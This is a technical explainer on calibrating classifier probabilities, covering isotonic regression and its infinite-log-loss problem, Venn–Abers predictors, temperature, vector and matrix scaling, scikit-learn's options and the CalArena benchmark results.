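Once the cases are sorted, fitting takes time proportional to the number of cases. In a test reported in *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026), scikit-learn fitted 6.5 million scores in two seconds on one processor core.

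Pooling can improve the ranking of the calibration cases. In the example, the original scores put a class 1 case above a class 0 case in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, for an AUC-ROC of 0.75. Pooling turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count as half, and AUC-ROC rises to 0.84. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers AUC-ROC on the calibration set. It can lower AUC-ROC on new data, where some of the pairs it ties were correctly ordered by the original scores.

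### Why the same fit minimises log loss

The problem above uses squared error, but its solution also has the lowest log loss of any non-decreasing correction. This is because, when a group of cases must share one value, the average label minimises both losses, and both losses rise as the value moves away from that average in either direction.

Two neighbouring groups whose averages are in the wrong order, such as 1 on the left and 0 on the right, must share a value in the best solution. Suppose instead that the left group had a strictly lower value than the right group. If the left value were below the left average, raising it slightly would lower the loss without breaking any constraint. Otherwise, the right value would be above the right average, and lowering it slightly would do the same. Either way, the solution would not be the best. Each merge in the algorithm is therefore necessary.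 When the algorithm stops, every group has its own average, which is the best value it could have.

The argument uses only the two facts, not the formula for the loss. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that the same fit is optimal for essentially every proper score with two classes, including those that are not smooth. They also note that the log loss result came first, when Ayer and colleagues showed that pooling maximises the likelihood.

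Proper scores are sums of regret over different thresholds, so the isotonic fit is the best non-decreasing correction for every threshold at once. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, on the calibration set, the corrected classifier does at least as well as the original however false positives are weighted against false negatives. Its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is therefore never lower on that set. Its calibration error there is zero because each corrected probability is the observed frequency in its group.

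### What it can correct

Isotonic regression can undo any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order, including the S-shape of forests and the inverted S-shape of naive Bayes, which the sigmoid fails to correct. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, give an example in which the sigmoid falls short however much data there is. With enough training data, some support vector machines give nearly every case a score close to −1 if its true probability is below 0.5, or close to 1 if it is above. A sigmoid can then report only two values. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those values are 0.25 and 0.75, and the log loss is 0.562, compared with 0.500 for the true probabilities. Isotonic regression can in principle close this gap, because tiny differences between scores near 1 can still put the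 cases in the right order.

*Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* tests isotonic regression on ad-click prediction, with plenty of data. A logistic regression was trained on five days of traffic with only a tenth of the non-clicks kept, so its probabilities were far too high. Isotonic regression, fitted on the sixth day, lowered ECE on the seventh from 0.41 to 0.0015. Most of the error came from the undersampling, so the Bayes formula would probably have removed much of it too.

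### What it costs

Isotonic regression can overfit small samples because it uses the labels to choose its groups, so it adapts to chance patterns in them. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes the simplest case, in which the calibration case with the highest score belongs to class 1. The fit then assigns a probability of 1 to every new case that scores higher. If the true probability at the top is 0.8, this happens with 80% of calibration sets. A larger calibration set narrows the range of scores affected but does not make the error less likely. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

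Isotonic regression gives every case in a group the same probability. Suppose a group of patients has true cancer risks from 1% to 6%, with an average of 3.5%. A doctor who used a 3% threshold for testing would send all of them for tests, although the original scores may have ranked the lower-risk patients below the others.

Isotonic regression can produce only a limited number of different values, because a group needs at least two cases to have a frequency of 1/2 and at least three to have a frequency of 1/3 or 2/3. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, use this to prove that n cases yield at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different values. For 1,000 cases the exact limit is 89, or about one value for every eleven cases.

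This coarseness makes a calibration guarantee possible. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that the ECE of isotonic regression on new cases shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, for any classifier and any population, provided that the calibration cases and the new ones are drawn independently from that population. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, because it gives every score its own probability. The bound falls slowly, though, roughly as n^(−1/6) for n calibration cases, so halving it takes about 64 times as many.

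Isotonic regression can't correct a wrong ranking, because it never reverses the order of the reported probabilities. Suppose a classifier reports 0.2 and 0.4 equally often, and the event happens in 50% of the cases with a report of 0.2 and 10% of those with a report of 0.4. Isotonic regression changes both reports to 0.3, which is calibrated but has a log loss of 0.611. Changing 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce the log loss to 0.509.

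*Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) loosens the ordering constraint by averaging a set of fits that may violate it slightly. Menon and colleagues instead train the classifier to rank well and then apply isotonic regression. They prove that if the scores rank cases exactly by their true probabilities, calibration recovers those probabilities. Cases that share a score then also share a true probability, so no grouping loss remains.

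### One surprise makes the log loss infinite

The calibration cases with the lowest scores usually belong to class 0, so isotonic regression gives them a class 1 probability of exactly 0. Any new case with a lower score also gets 0. If one of those new cases belongs to class 1, the log loss of the whole test set is infinite.

Isotonic regression often causes an infinite log loss by giving a probability of 0 to a test case that belongs to class 1. If the lowest-scoring class 1 case across the calibration and test sets is in the test set, the fit will almost always give it a probability of 0, provided that class 0 dominates the low scores. The chance that this case is in the test set is about one half when the two sets contain the same number of class 1 cases, and about 91% when the test set contains ten times as many. The same problem can occur at the top of the scale, when a class 0 case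 gets a probability of 1. Vovk and colleagues prove that under realistic conditions an infinite loss becomes almost certain as the test set grows.

### Clipping and smoothing

The simplest fix is to clip the corrected probabilities so that none is exactly 0 or 1, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) did when computing log loss in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*. The "clip" setting in scikit-learn's isotonic regression, described in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), instead moves scores outside the calibration range to the nearest end of that range, so the corrected probability can still be 0.

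Vovk and colleagues call clipping ad hoc because nothing in the data determines the floor. Berta and colleagues instead apply the Laplace correction to each group, so the floor depends on the number of cases in the group. A group of 98 class 0 cases gets a probability of 1/100, and a group of two gets 1/4. Applying the correction after the fit can give a lower probability to a higher score. A single class 0 case with the lowest score would get 1/3, while the next group up, with 10 class 1 cases out of 100, would get 0.108.

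A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested avoiding this by adding two imaginary cases before fitting, a class 1 case with a score below all the real ones and a class 0 case with a score above them. The bottom group then always contains a class 1 case, and the top group always contains a class 0 case. In the eight-case example, the corrected probabilities become 1/3 for cases 1 and 2, 1/2 for cases 3 and 4, and 3/5 for the other four.

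### Centred isotonic regression

Centred isotonic regression removes most of the flat stretches. It pools in the same way, then replaces each merged group with a single point at the group's average score, with the group's average label as its height. It then joins the points with straight lines. Oron and Flournoy (2017) designed the method in *Centered Isotonic Regression* for studies of how patients respond to different doses of a drug, where researchers expect the response to keep rising.

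Suppose the eight cases have scores 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.8. Cases 3 and 4 become one point with score 0.35 and height 1/2, and cases 5 to 7 become one point with score 0.6 and height 2/3.

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Centred | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

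Oron and Flournoy justify centring with an argument about bias. If the true probability rises from one dose to the next, any fall in the observed frequencies must be partly due to chance. Averaging the frequencies gives a flat stretch, which removes some of that error but still understates the rise. In their simulations of typical dose studies, centring substantially reduced estimation error when such reversals occurred. Those studies have few doses with several patients each, whereas nearly every case in a calibration set has its own score. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over.

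Centring is designed to keep runs of exact 0s and 1s, so log loss can still be infinite. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes a similar method that joins the groups with straight lines so that different reports stay different. This method has the same limitation at the ends. The guarantee that Rossellini and colleagues proved doesn't apply to either method, because it depends on merging scores.

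### Venn–Abers predictors

Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, deal with the zeros by asking how much one more case could change the fit. "Abers" comes from the initials of the five authors of the 1955 paper. For a new case with score s, the method takes three steps:

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, run isotonic regression, and call its corrected probability p₀.
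2. Do the same with the label 1, and call the result p₁.
3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁, or merge the two into one number.

The merged probability is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

The formula minimizes the worst-case regret. If the case belongs to class 1, p₁ was the appropriate probability to report, and using p instead adds ln(p₁/p) to the log loss. If it belongs to class 0, p₀ was appropriate, and using p adds ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). Raising p lowers the first amount and increases the second, so the larger is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives p/(1 − p) = p₁/(1 − p₀), which rearranges to the formula.

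With the same eight calibration cases, three new cases get these probabilities:

| Score of the new case | Isotonic | p₀ | p₁ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 |

If the case at 0.05 had label 1, it would come before two class 0 cases, and isotonic regression would merge the three into a group with a class 1 frequency of 1/3. The merged probability can therefore never be 0. With 10 calibration cases of class 1 and 90 of class 0, it always lies between 1/92 and 11/12. These bounds equal Platt's softened targets, but here they follow from the method and don't have to be chosen.

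#### The guarantee and its limits

Of the two numbers, the one computed with the case's true label is perfectly calibrated if all the cases come independently from the same population. That number comes from a fit to the calibration set plus the new case with its true label, and the new case is equally likely to be any member of this enlarged set. Each value in the fit is the frequency of class 1 in its group, so among cases with a value of 0.3, the chance of class 1 is 30%. This holds for a calibration set of any size.

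The user doesn't know the true label, so they can't tell which of the two numbers is calibrated. The calibration guarantee doesn't cover the probability obtained by merging them. A useless method can also satisfy the guarantee. Vovk and Petej's example is a predictor that ignores the features and reports the overall frequency of class 1, computed once with an extra 0 and once with an extra 1.

The width of the interval is useful, so Vovk and Petej advise against replacing the interval with a single number except to compare methods. The interval widens when the sample is small and plain isotonic regression overfits (*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, 2024), and it shrinks to a point as the sample grows (*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

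Running two fits for every new case would be slow, but Vovk and colleagues showed how to compute all the possible answers in advance, so each new case needs only a quick search through a sorted list. They also introduced a version that splits the data into several parts, uses each in turn as the calibration set, and combines the results with geometric means.

Vovk and colleagues tested isotonic regression, Venn–Abers and Platt scaling on Adult, a census dataset, with 4,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and about 43,800 test cases. Plain isotonic regression had an infinite log loss with all six classifiers. The merged Venn–Abers probabilities had a lower log loss than Platt scaling with every classifier (0.328 to 0.355, compared with 0.343 to 0.384). Under the Brier score, which is bounded, plain isotonic regression and Venn–Abers were nearly tied when the calibration set was large.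 The main benefit of Venn–Abers on large calibration sets is therefore that it avoids probabilities of exactly zero or one.

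## How are the corrections extended to more than two classes?

Platt scaling and isotonic regression each turn one number into another. That is enough with two classes, because raising the probability of class 1 from 0.7 to 0.8 fixes class 0 at 0.2. With three classes, the same correction leaves 0.2 to divide between the other two, and the fitted curve does not determine the split. Isotonic regression also has to sort the cases by score, but probability vectors have no such order. For example, neither (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) nor (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is higher than the other. Binning whole vectors soon leaves too few cases per bin as the number of classes grows. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes and 8,008 for seven.

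### One correction per class

The oldest method, one-versus-rest, splits the problem into two-class problems. For each class k, the developer fits a separate correction that estimates the chance of class k from p_k. For a new case, the developer applies each correction to its class's probability, then divides each result by their total, because the results rarely sum to 1.

Suppose a classifier for classes A, B and C outputs only three probability vectors, each equally often. With enough data, isotonic regression would produce the values in the third column of this table.

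| Report (A, B, C) | Actual frequencies | After one curve per class | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.11, 0.33, 0.56) |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.11, 0.56, 0.33) |

The curve for B takes only B's probability as input. The first two rows both give B a probability of 0.3, but B occurs in 20% of one group and 40% of the other, so the curve returns their average, 0.3, for both. The same happens to C in the first and third rows. Each column of corrected values is calibrated for its own class, but the first row sums to 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 lowers A from the correct 0.6 to 0.5.

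The separate curves can change the order of the classes within a vector, though dividing by the total cannot. In the second row, the top class changes from A to C, which raises accuracy from 40% to 53%. However, curves fitted to little data can also replace a right label with a wrong one. One-versus-rest lowers the log loss in this example from 1.088 to 0.959. Replacing each vector with the actual frequencies would lower it to 0.946.

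Another way to use two-class models is to arrange them in a tree. At each branch, a model estimates the probability that the case belongs to each half of the remaining classes. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities on the path to it, and the class probabilities always sum to 1. Leathart, Frank and colleagues found in *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2019) that the two-class models' small errors accumulate along the path. On a task with 1,000 kinds of object, the first branch was well calibrated, but the tree became more underconfident with every level.

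On a dataset of microbes with 20 classes, their tree was right 80% of the time but had a log loss of 5.92, about twice that of a uniform guess. Correcting the final probability vector with vector scaling, one of the methods below, lowered the log loss to 1.88, but accuracy fell to 77%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the whole vector with a single number T:

q_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

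where the sum runs over all the classes.

| T | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.523, 0.279, 0.198) | Softer |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | None |
| 0.5 | (0.907, 0.074, 0.019) | Sharper |

For T = 0.5, the calculation squares the probabilities to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.54. An overconfident classifier needs T above 1, and an underconfident forest needs T below 1. The two-class forest in the Platt scaling example needed its log-odds multiplied by 2.02, which is the same as T = 0.495.

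Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, because ln(q_i / q_j) = (1/T) × ln(p_i / p_j). The top class and the accuracy therefore don't change. The new top probability depends on all the original probabilities. At T = 0.5, a top probability of 0.5 becomes 0.51 if the original probabilities are (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), but 0.67 if they are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling. A neural network computes a score z_k, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before this step. The method also works on the logarithms of the probabilities, because they differ from the logits only by an amount that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. According to scikit-learn's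 *Probability calibration*, the library's version uses a classifier's own decision scores or, for classifiers without them, such as forests, the logarithms of the probabilities. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues compared the two inputs on image classifiers and got Brier scores that agreed to the fifth decimal place.

To find T, the developer minimises log loss on the calibration set. With α = 1/T, a case whose true class is y has a loss of −α ln p_y + ln Σ p_j^α. The slope of this loss with respect to α is

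Σ q_j ln p_j − ln p_y

At the best α, these slopes average to zero over the calibration set. The slope never falls as α grows, because its rate of change is the variance of ln p_j under q. The loss therefore has no false minimum, and a simple search finds the best α. If the classifier is right on every calibration case, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the software needs some smoothing to keep T above 0.

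Software errors have affected even this one-number fit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 1,365 combinations of model and data, the 2017 program raised the average log loss by 0.028, whereas a working version lowered it by 0.015. The program's developers have since fixed the fault.

A forest's exact zeros cause the same problem in temperature scaling as in Platt scaling on the log-odds. scikit-learn adds a tiny constant to each probability before taking the logarithm. If the constant is 10⁻⁷, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the log loss from 16 to 32 for a case where the forest gave the true class a probability of zero. A few such cases can keep the fitted T too high for all the others.

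### Vector and matrix scaling

A single temperature T cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, or one that consistently gives a rare class too much probability. Guo and colleagues also proposed two versions with more parameters. Both compute a weight for each class and divide it by the sum of the weights.

| Method | Weight of class k | Numbers to fit | 7 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
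|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | p_k^(1/T) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | e^(b_k) × p_k^(a_k) | 2K | 14 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | e^(b_k) × product over j of p_j^(W_kj) | K(K + 1) | 56 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

In vector scaling, a_k sharpens or softens class k, and e^(b_k) multiplies its probability. Suppose class 3 occurs more often than the classifier reports, and the fit sets e^(b_3) to 3 and changes nothing else. The vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) then has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, which normalize to (0.583, 0.167, 0.25). Class 3 now ranks above class 2, and in other cases it could rank above the top class. With two classes, vector scaling is the same as beta calibration, because the log-odds become a_1 ln p_1 − a_0 ln p_0 plus a constant.

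Matrix scaling lets the probability of one class affect the weight of another. If an image classifier often gives "truck" a high probability when the image shows a car, matrix scaling can raise the weight of "car" based on the probability of "truck".

Berta and colleagues show that matrix scaling is exactly the right correction when the logits of the cases in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, with different averages but the same spread across classes. The logarithm of each class's density is a quadratic function of the logits. When the spreads are the same, the quadratic part is the same for every class and cancels, as it did in the derivation of Platt's sigmoid. If the spreads differ, the quadratic part stays, and the correction needs K³ + K² + K parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes.

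*Beyond Temperature Scaling* (Kull et al., 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, in which the same formula follows from assuming that the reports for each class have a Dirichlet distribution, an extension of the beta distribution to probability vectors. Suppose the reports for cases of class k have a density proportional to the product of p_j^(α_kj − 1). By Bayes' rule, the calibrated probability of class k is proportional to this density times the frequency of class k. The factors p_j^(−1) are common to all classes and cancel, which leaves matrix scaling with W_kj = α_kj. Unlike plain matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration is fitted with a penalty on large off-diagonal entries of W and large values of b.

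### Penalties that depend on the amount of data

Matrix scaling can fail badly on small calibration sets. Berta and colleagues corrected networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the change in log loss on test images.

| Network | Temperature | Vector | Matrix, no penalty | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | −0.958 | +28.98 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
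| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.598 | +35.36 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.266 | +8.20 | +0.166 | −0.273 |

Matrix scaling without a penalty left all three networks with log losses far above 4.6, the log loss of a uniform guess over a hundred classes. But the single number fitted by temperature scaling isn't always enough, since LeNet-5 improved twice as much with corrections for each class.

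Structured matrix scaling, their own method, applies temperature scaling first. It then fits a matrix with diagonal entries 1 + v_k and off-diagonal entries M_kj, together with the constants b_k, by minimising

average log loss + (K/n) × (Σ b_k² + Σ v_k²) + (K(K − 1)/n) × Σ M_kj²

where n is the number of calibration cases. If b, v and M are all zero, the result is plain temperature scaling. The penalties do not remove any parameters. They make each one costly to move away from zero, and the cost falls as n grows.

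With seven classes and 396 calibration cases, moving one off-diagonal entry from 0 to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.027 to the objective, so the fit makes that change only if it lowers the average log loss by more than 0.027. Moving one diagonal entry by the same amount adds 0.004. With a hundred times as many cases, both penalties are a hundred times smaller. The correction therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data, moves towards vector scaling with more, and uses the full matrix only when the data support it.

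Temperature scaling is applied first because a penalty on the matrix affects a confident classifier, which has large logits, differently from a less confident one. Putting all classifiers on a common scale lets one setting work for all of them. Dirichlet calibration weakens its off-diagonal penalty as the number of entries grows. Berta and colleagues tried both penalties that weaken and penalties that grow with the number of entries, and found that the growing ones generally did better.

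Berta and colleagues compared the methods on 1,365 combinations covering 65 tabular datasets. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised average log loss by 0.064, while Dirichlet calibration lowered it by 0.009, temperature scaling by 0.015 and structured matrix scaling by 0.021. The comparison puts Dirichlet calibration at a slight disadvantage. Its designers recommend searching for the best penalty on each dataset, but Berta and colleagues used one fixed value because the method was already very slow.

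For the thousand classes of ImageNet, any full matrix was considered too large to fit. The version with only diagonal entries and constants lowered one network's log loss by 0.037, compared with 0.035 for temperature scaling. Vector scaling without a penalty raised it by 0.007.

### Isotonic regression for whole vectors

One-versus-rest isotonic regression fits each curve as well as possible and then changes the results by normalising them. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) is aimed at this weakness. The three-vector example shows what there is to gain. Suppose the curves are chosen together, so that the values fit after the division and not before it:

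- The curve for A returns 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6 for reports of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.
- The curve for B returns 0.2 and 0.25 for reports of 0.3 and 0.5.
- The curve for C returns 0.2 and 0.25 for reports of 0.2 and 0.3.

All three curves are non-decreasing. For the second vector they give (0.05, 0.2, 0.25), which normalises to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and exactly matches the actual frequencies. The other two rows also match. The fit would not be perfect on real data, but the example shows that the error came from fitting the curves separately.

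*Brenier Isotonic Regression* (Bao, Eshraghi and Wang, 2026) extends the idea of a non-decreasing function to vectors. A non-decreasing function of one input is the slope of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. With several inputs, the slope becomes the gradient, which lists the slopes in each direction, so the natural extension is a map that is the gradient of a convex function. Yann Brenier proved that such maps move one distribution onto another with the least total squared distance. Temperature scaling is such a map when its inputs are log-probabilities, because it is the gradient of T × ln Σ exp(z_j / T).

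There is little independent evidence on either method. The CalArena benchmark excludes Bao and colleagues' method because it was too slow to fit, especially with many classes, and Arad and Rosset's because Berta and colleagues found no published code for it. The benchmark's isotonic results therefore come from one-versus-rest versions.

### A forest that sorts people into seven weight classes

In a study of obesity, *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) recalibrates a random forest that uses personal characteristics to sort people into seven classes. The public dataset has 2,111 participants. The forest was trained on three quarters of them and produced probability vectors for the other 528. Vennos and colleagues fitted the corrections on 396 of these vectors and tested them on the remaining 132.

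Their correction compares each class with a baseline class, here normal weight:

q_k / q_0 = δ_k × (p_k / p_0)^(γ_k)

The formula has 12 numbers for seven classes, a δ and a γ for each class except the baseline. It resembles vector scaling, but its results depend slightly on which class is the baseline. Setting every δ and γ to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the formula can be used to test calibration statistically. The test involves refitting the formula to the cases under examination and checking whether log loss falls by more than chance would explain. A small p-value is evidence of poor calibration.

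| Correction | Accuracy | ECE (12 bins) | Labels changed | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 0.127 | | 0.014 |
| Vennos and colleagues' formula | 81.1% | 0.073 | 2.3% | 0.167 |
| Histogram binning, extended to several classes | 81.0% | 0.083 | 3.0% | 0.068 |
| An earlier method (Xu, Davoine and Denœux, 2015) | 81.1% | 0.078 | 3.0% | 0.014 |

The six fitted exponents γ range from 1.7 to 4.7, corresponding to temperatures between 0.21 and 0.58. All are above 1, so the forest was underconfident, as forests often are. For one class, with γ = 2.39 and δ = 1.17, a reported probability 2.5 times that of normal weight becomes about 10 times that of normal weight after correction.

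The test set is too small to support firm conclusions. The rise in accuracy comes from three people whose labels changed from wrong to right, and no other labels changed. The forest's accuracy on the calibration cases was 85.1%, which differs from its test accuracy by more than the correction gained, even though both sets are random parts of the same held-out data. With about 11 cases per bin, even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE close to 0.09, so the differences between the three corrected values mean little.

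Vennos and colleagues do not report log loss for the forest, but their test results allow an estimate of how much the correction lowered it. The test statistic is twice the fall in total log loss from refitting the formula. Applying the formula twice gives another formula of the same form, so refitting reaches the same lowest loss from the original probabilities as from the corrected ones. The p-values of 0.014 before correction and 0.167 after it correspond to statistics of about 25.2 and 16.6. Half the difference, 4.3, is the fall in total log loss, so the correction lowered average log loss by about 0.03 on the 132 test cases.

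They left temperature and vector scaling out of this comparison, reasoning that a forest has no logits. The exclusion was unnecessary, since both methods work on log-probabilities, and it leaves open whether one parameter would have done as well as twelve. They did compare temperature scaling with their formula on a ten-class image classifier, where the ECEs were 0.020 and 0.021 respectively. The temperature-scaled probabilities still failed their calibration test (p = 0.002), mainly for cats and dogs.

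### What scikit-learn offers

scikit-learn corrects probabilities through a class described in scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*, which has three methods:

- "sigmoid", the default, is Platt scaling. It works one-versus-rest and then normalises.
- "isotonic" is isotonic regression, also one-versus-rest. The documentation advises against it with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases.
- "temperature" handles all the classes at once. It arrived in version 1.8, so older guides list only two methods.

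The documentation suggests that "sigmoid" may suit a very poorly calibrated classifier on very unbalanced classes because, unlike temperature scaling, it has an additional constant that can shift probability from common classes to rare ones. For classifiers without a separate decision score, such as forests, the sigmoid takes the raw probability as input instead of the log-odds, which causes the distortions that Platt scaling produces on raw probabilities.

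By default, the class splits the data into five parts, trains a copy of the classifier on four, fits the correction on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. It then averages the five corrected vectors. Averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, but the effect should be small because the five copies share most of their training data and should disagree little. A rare class may be missing from one of the five training sets, in which case that copy gives it a probability of 0, which lowers the class's average probability.

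The list of methods does not include vector, matrix or Dirichlet scaling. Berta and colleagues provide structured matrix scaling in a separate Python package, probmetrics, which accepts probabilities from any classifier.

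## Which correction works best, and when does none help?

Every correction learns from labelled cases, so a developer has to choose those cases before choosing a method.

### Where the calibration cases come from

The training data are the easiest source of cases for fitting a correction, but they give misleading results. A large forest of fully grown trees separates the two classes almost perfectly on its training cases, so isotonic regression fitted to the probabilities it reports for them would give most new cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

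A held-out calibration set avoids this bias but leaves fewer cases for training. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested corrections on 30 real two-class datasets, using eight tenths of each dataset to train the forest, one tenth to fit the correction and one tenth to test. An uncorrected forest needs no calibration set, so it can also train on that tenth. With a small dataset, the forest loses training cases and the correction also has few cases to learn from. For example, a dataset of 208 sonar echoes leaves about 21 for calibration.

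Cross-validation, the default in scikit-learn's correction class, uses every case both to train the classifier and to fit the correction. With the default of five parts, it trains the classifier five times.

With a random forest, the developer can fit the correction without holding out data or doing extra training, by averaging, for each training case, only the trees whose bootstrap samples left it out. In a forest of 100, each of these out-of-bag reports comes from about 37 trees, while the correction will be applied to reports from all 100. This difference has little effect. In the earlier example where each tree is wrong on 8% of cases, the calibration slope is 1.18 for 37 trees and 1.19 for 100.

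Shaker and Hüllermeier compared calibrating on out-of-bag cases with calibrating on a separate set, using their 30 datasets. Out-of-bag cases gave significantly better accuracy, Brier scores and log loss for Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers and Boström's sharpening formula. The exception was a method that combines the trees' rankings of the cases and then applies isotonic regression. Its Brier score and log loss got worse. They cite a 2019 study by Johansson and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion with four methods.

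### How many cases a correction needs

In a 2005 study, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted how each correction improved as the calibration set grew. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was as good or better. Many guides still repeat this rule.

In their experiment on artificial data, Shaker and Hüllermeier also ranked the corrections for forests by how much calibration data they needed. Boström's formula needed the least, followed by beta calibration, Platt scaling, Venn–Abers, isotonic regression and the ranking method. Isotonic regression did poorly with little calibration data and well with plenty, as it had in 2005.

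A standard large-sample result explains the pattern for methods with a fixed formula. If the formula can fit the true correction, each number estimated from n calibration cases adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new cases. Platt scaling estimates two numbers, so it adds about 1/n, which is 0.01 with 100 cases and 0.001 with 1,000. The correction lowers log loss only if it removes more calibration loss than that. On average, Platt scaling would make a classifier with a calibration loss of 0.005 worse with 100 calibration cases and better with 1,000.

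Another drawback of isotonic regression is that it can give the true class a probability of exactly 0. A new case of class 1 gets a probability of 0 only if it scores lower than all m calibration cases of class 1. It is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of these m + 1 cases, so the chance of this is at most 1/(m + 1). The same argument applies to a new case of class 0 that scores higher than all the calibration cases of class 0. Weighted by how common each class is, the two chances add up to at most about 2/n for n calibration cases, however unbalanced the classes are.

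Each of these surprises adds at most 1 to the Brier score, counting one squared error per case, but 36 to the log loss if the software clips at double precision. Zeros can therefore add up to 2/n to the average Brier score and up to 72/n to the average log loss. With 1,000 calibration cases, those limits are 0.002 and 0.072.

The forests in Shaker and Hüllermeier's study fit this calculation. The table compares isotonic regression with an uncorrected tuned forest. Calibration cases make up a tenth of each dataset.

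| Dataset | Calibration cases | Limit, 72/n | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar echoes | 21 | 3.4 | +1.93 | +0.011 |
| Diabetes | 77 | 0.94 | +0.61 | +0.012 |
| QSAR (chemicals) | 106 | 0.68 | +0.57 | +0.006 |
| Spam emails | 460 | 0.16 | +0.13 | −0.002 |
| Software defects (jm1) | 1,088 | 0.07 | +0.05 | +0.002 |

The rise in log loss stays below the limit on all 30 datasets and often comes close to it on the larger ones. For spam emails, isotonic regression improved the Brier score but raised the log loss by 79%. Platt scaling improved both.

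### The CalArena benchmark

Small studies of corrections often contradict one another. To resolve these disagreements, Berta and colleagues built the CalArena benchmark, which has nearly 2,000 experiments (1,791 by the counts they list). Each experiment pairs a trained classifier with a dataset. They fit the correction to the classifier's reports on validation cases, then measure how much it improves the Brier score on test cases.

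The data come from three sources. TabRepo has predictions by eight common methods, including random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, on tabular datasets. TabArena has predictions by 11 newer and stronger tabular models. The third source is a collection of image classifiers.

To combine results from such different datasets, Berta and colleagues compute each correction's win rate, the share of competing methods it beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. The uncorrected classifier is one of the competing methods. A small win raises the win rate as much as a large one, so they also report average improvements.

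#### Two classes

The three best corrections for two classes, averaged over the three sources, were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt's line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + a × z + g × z², where z is the log-odds of the classifier's report

The squared term allows for scores that spread more widely in one class than in the other. Spline calibration, which fits a flexible smooth curve with a penalty for bending, came fourth.

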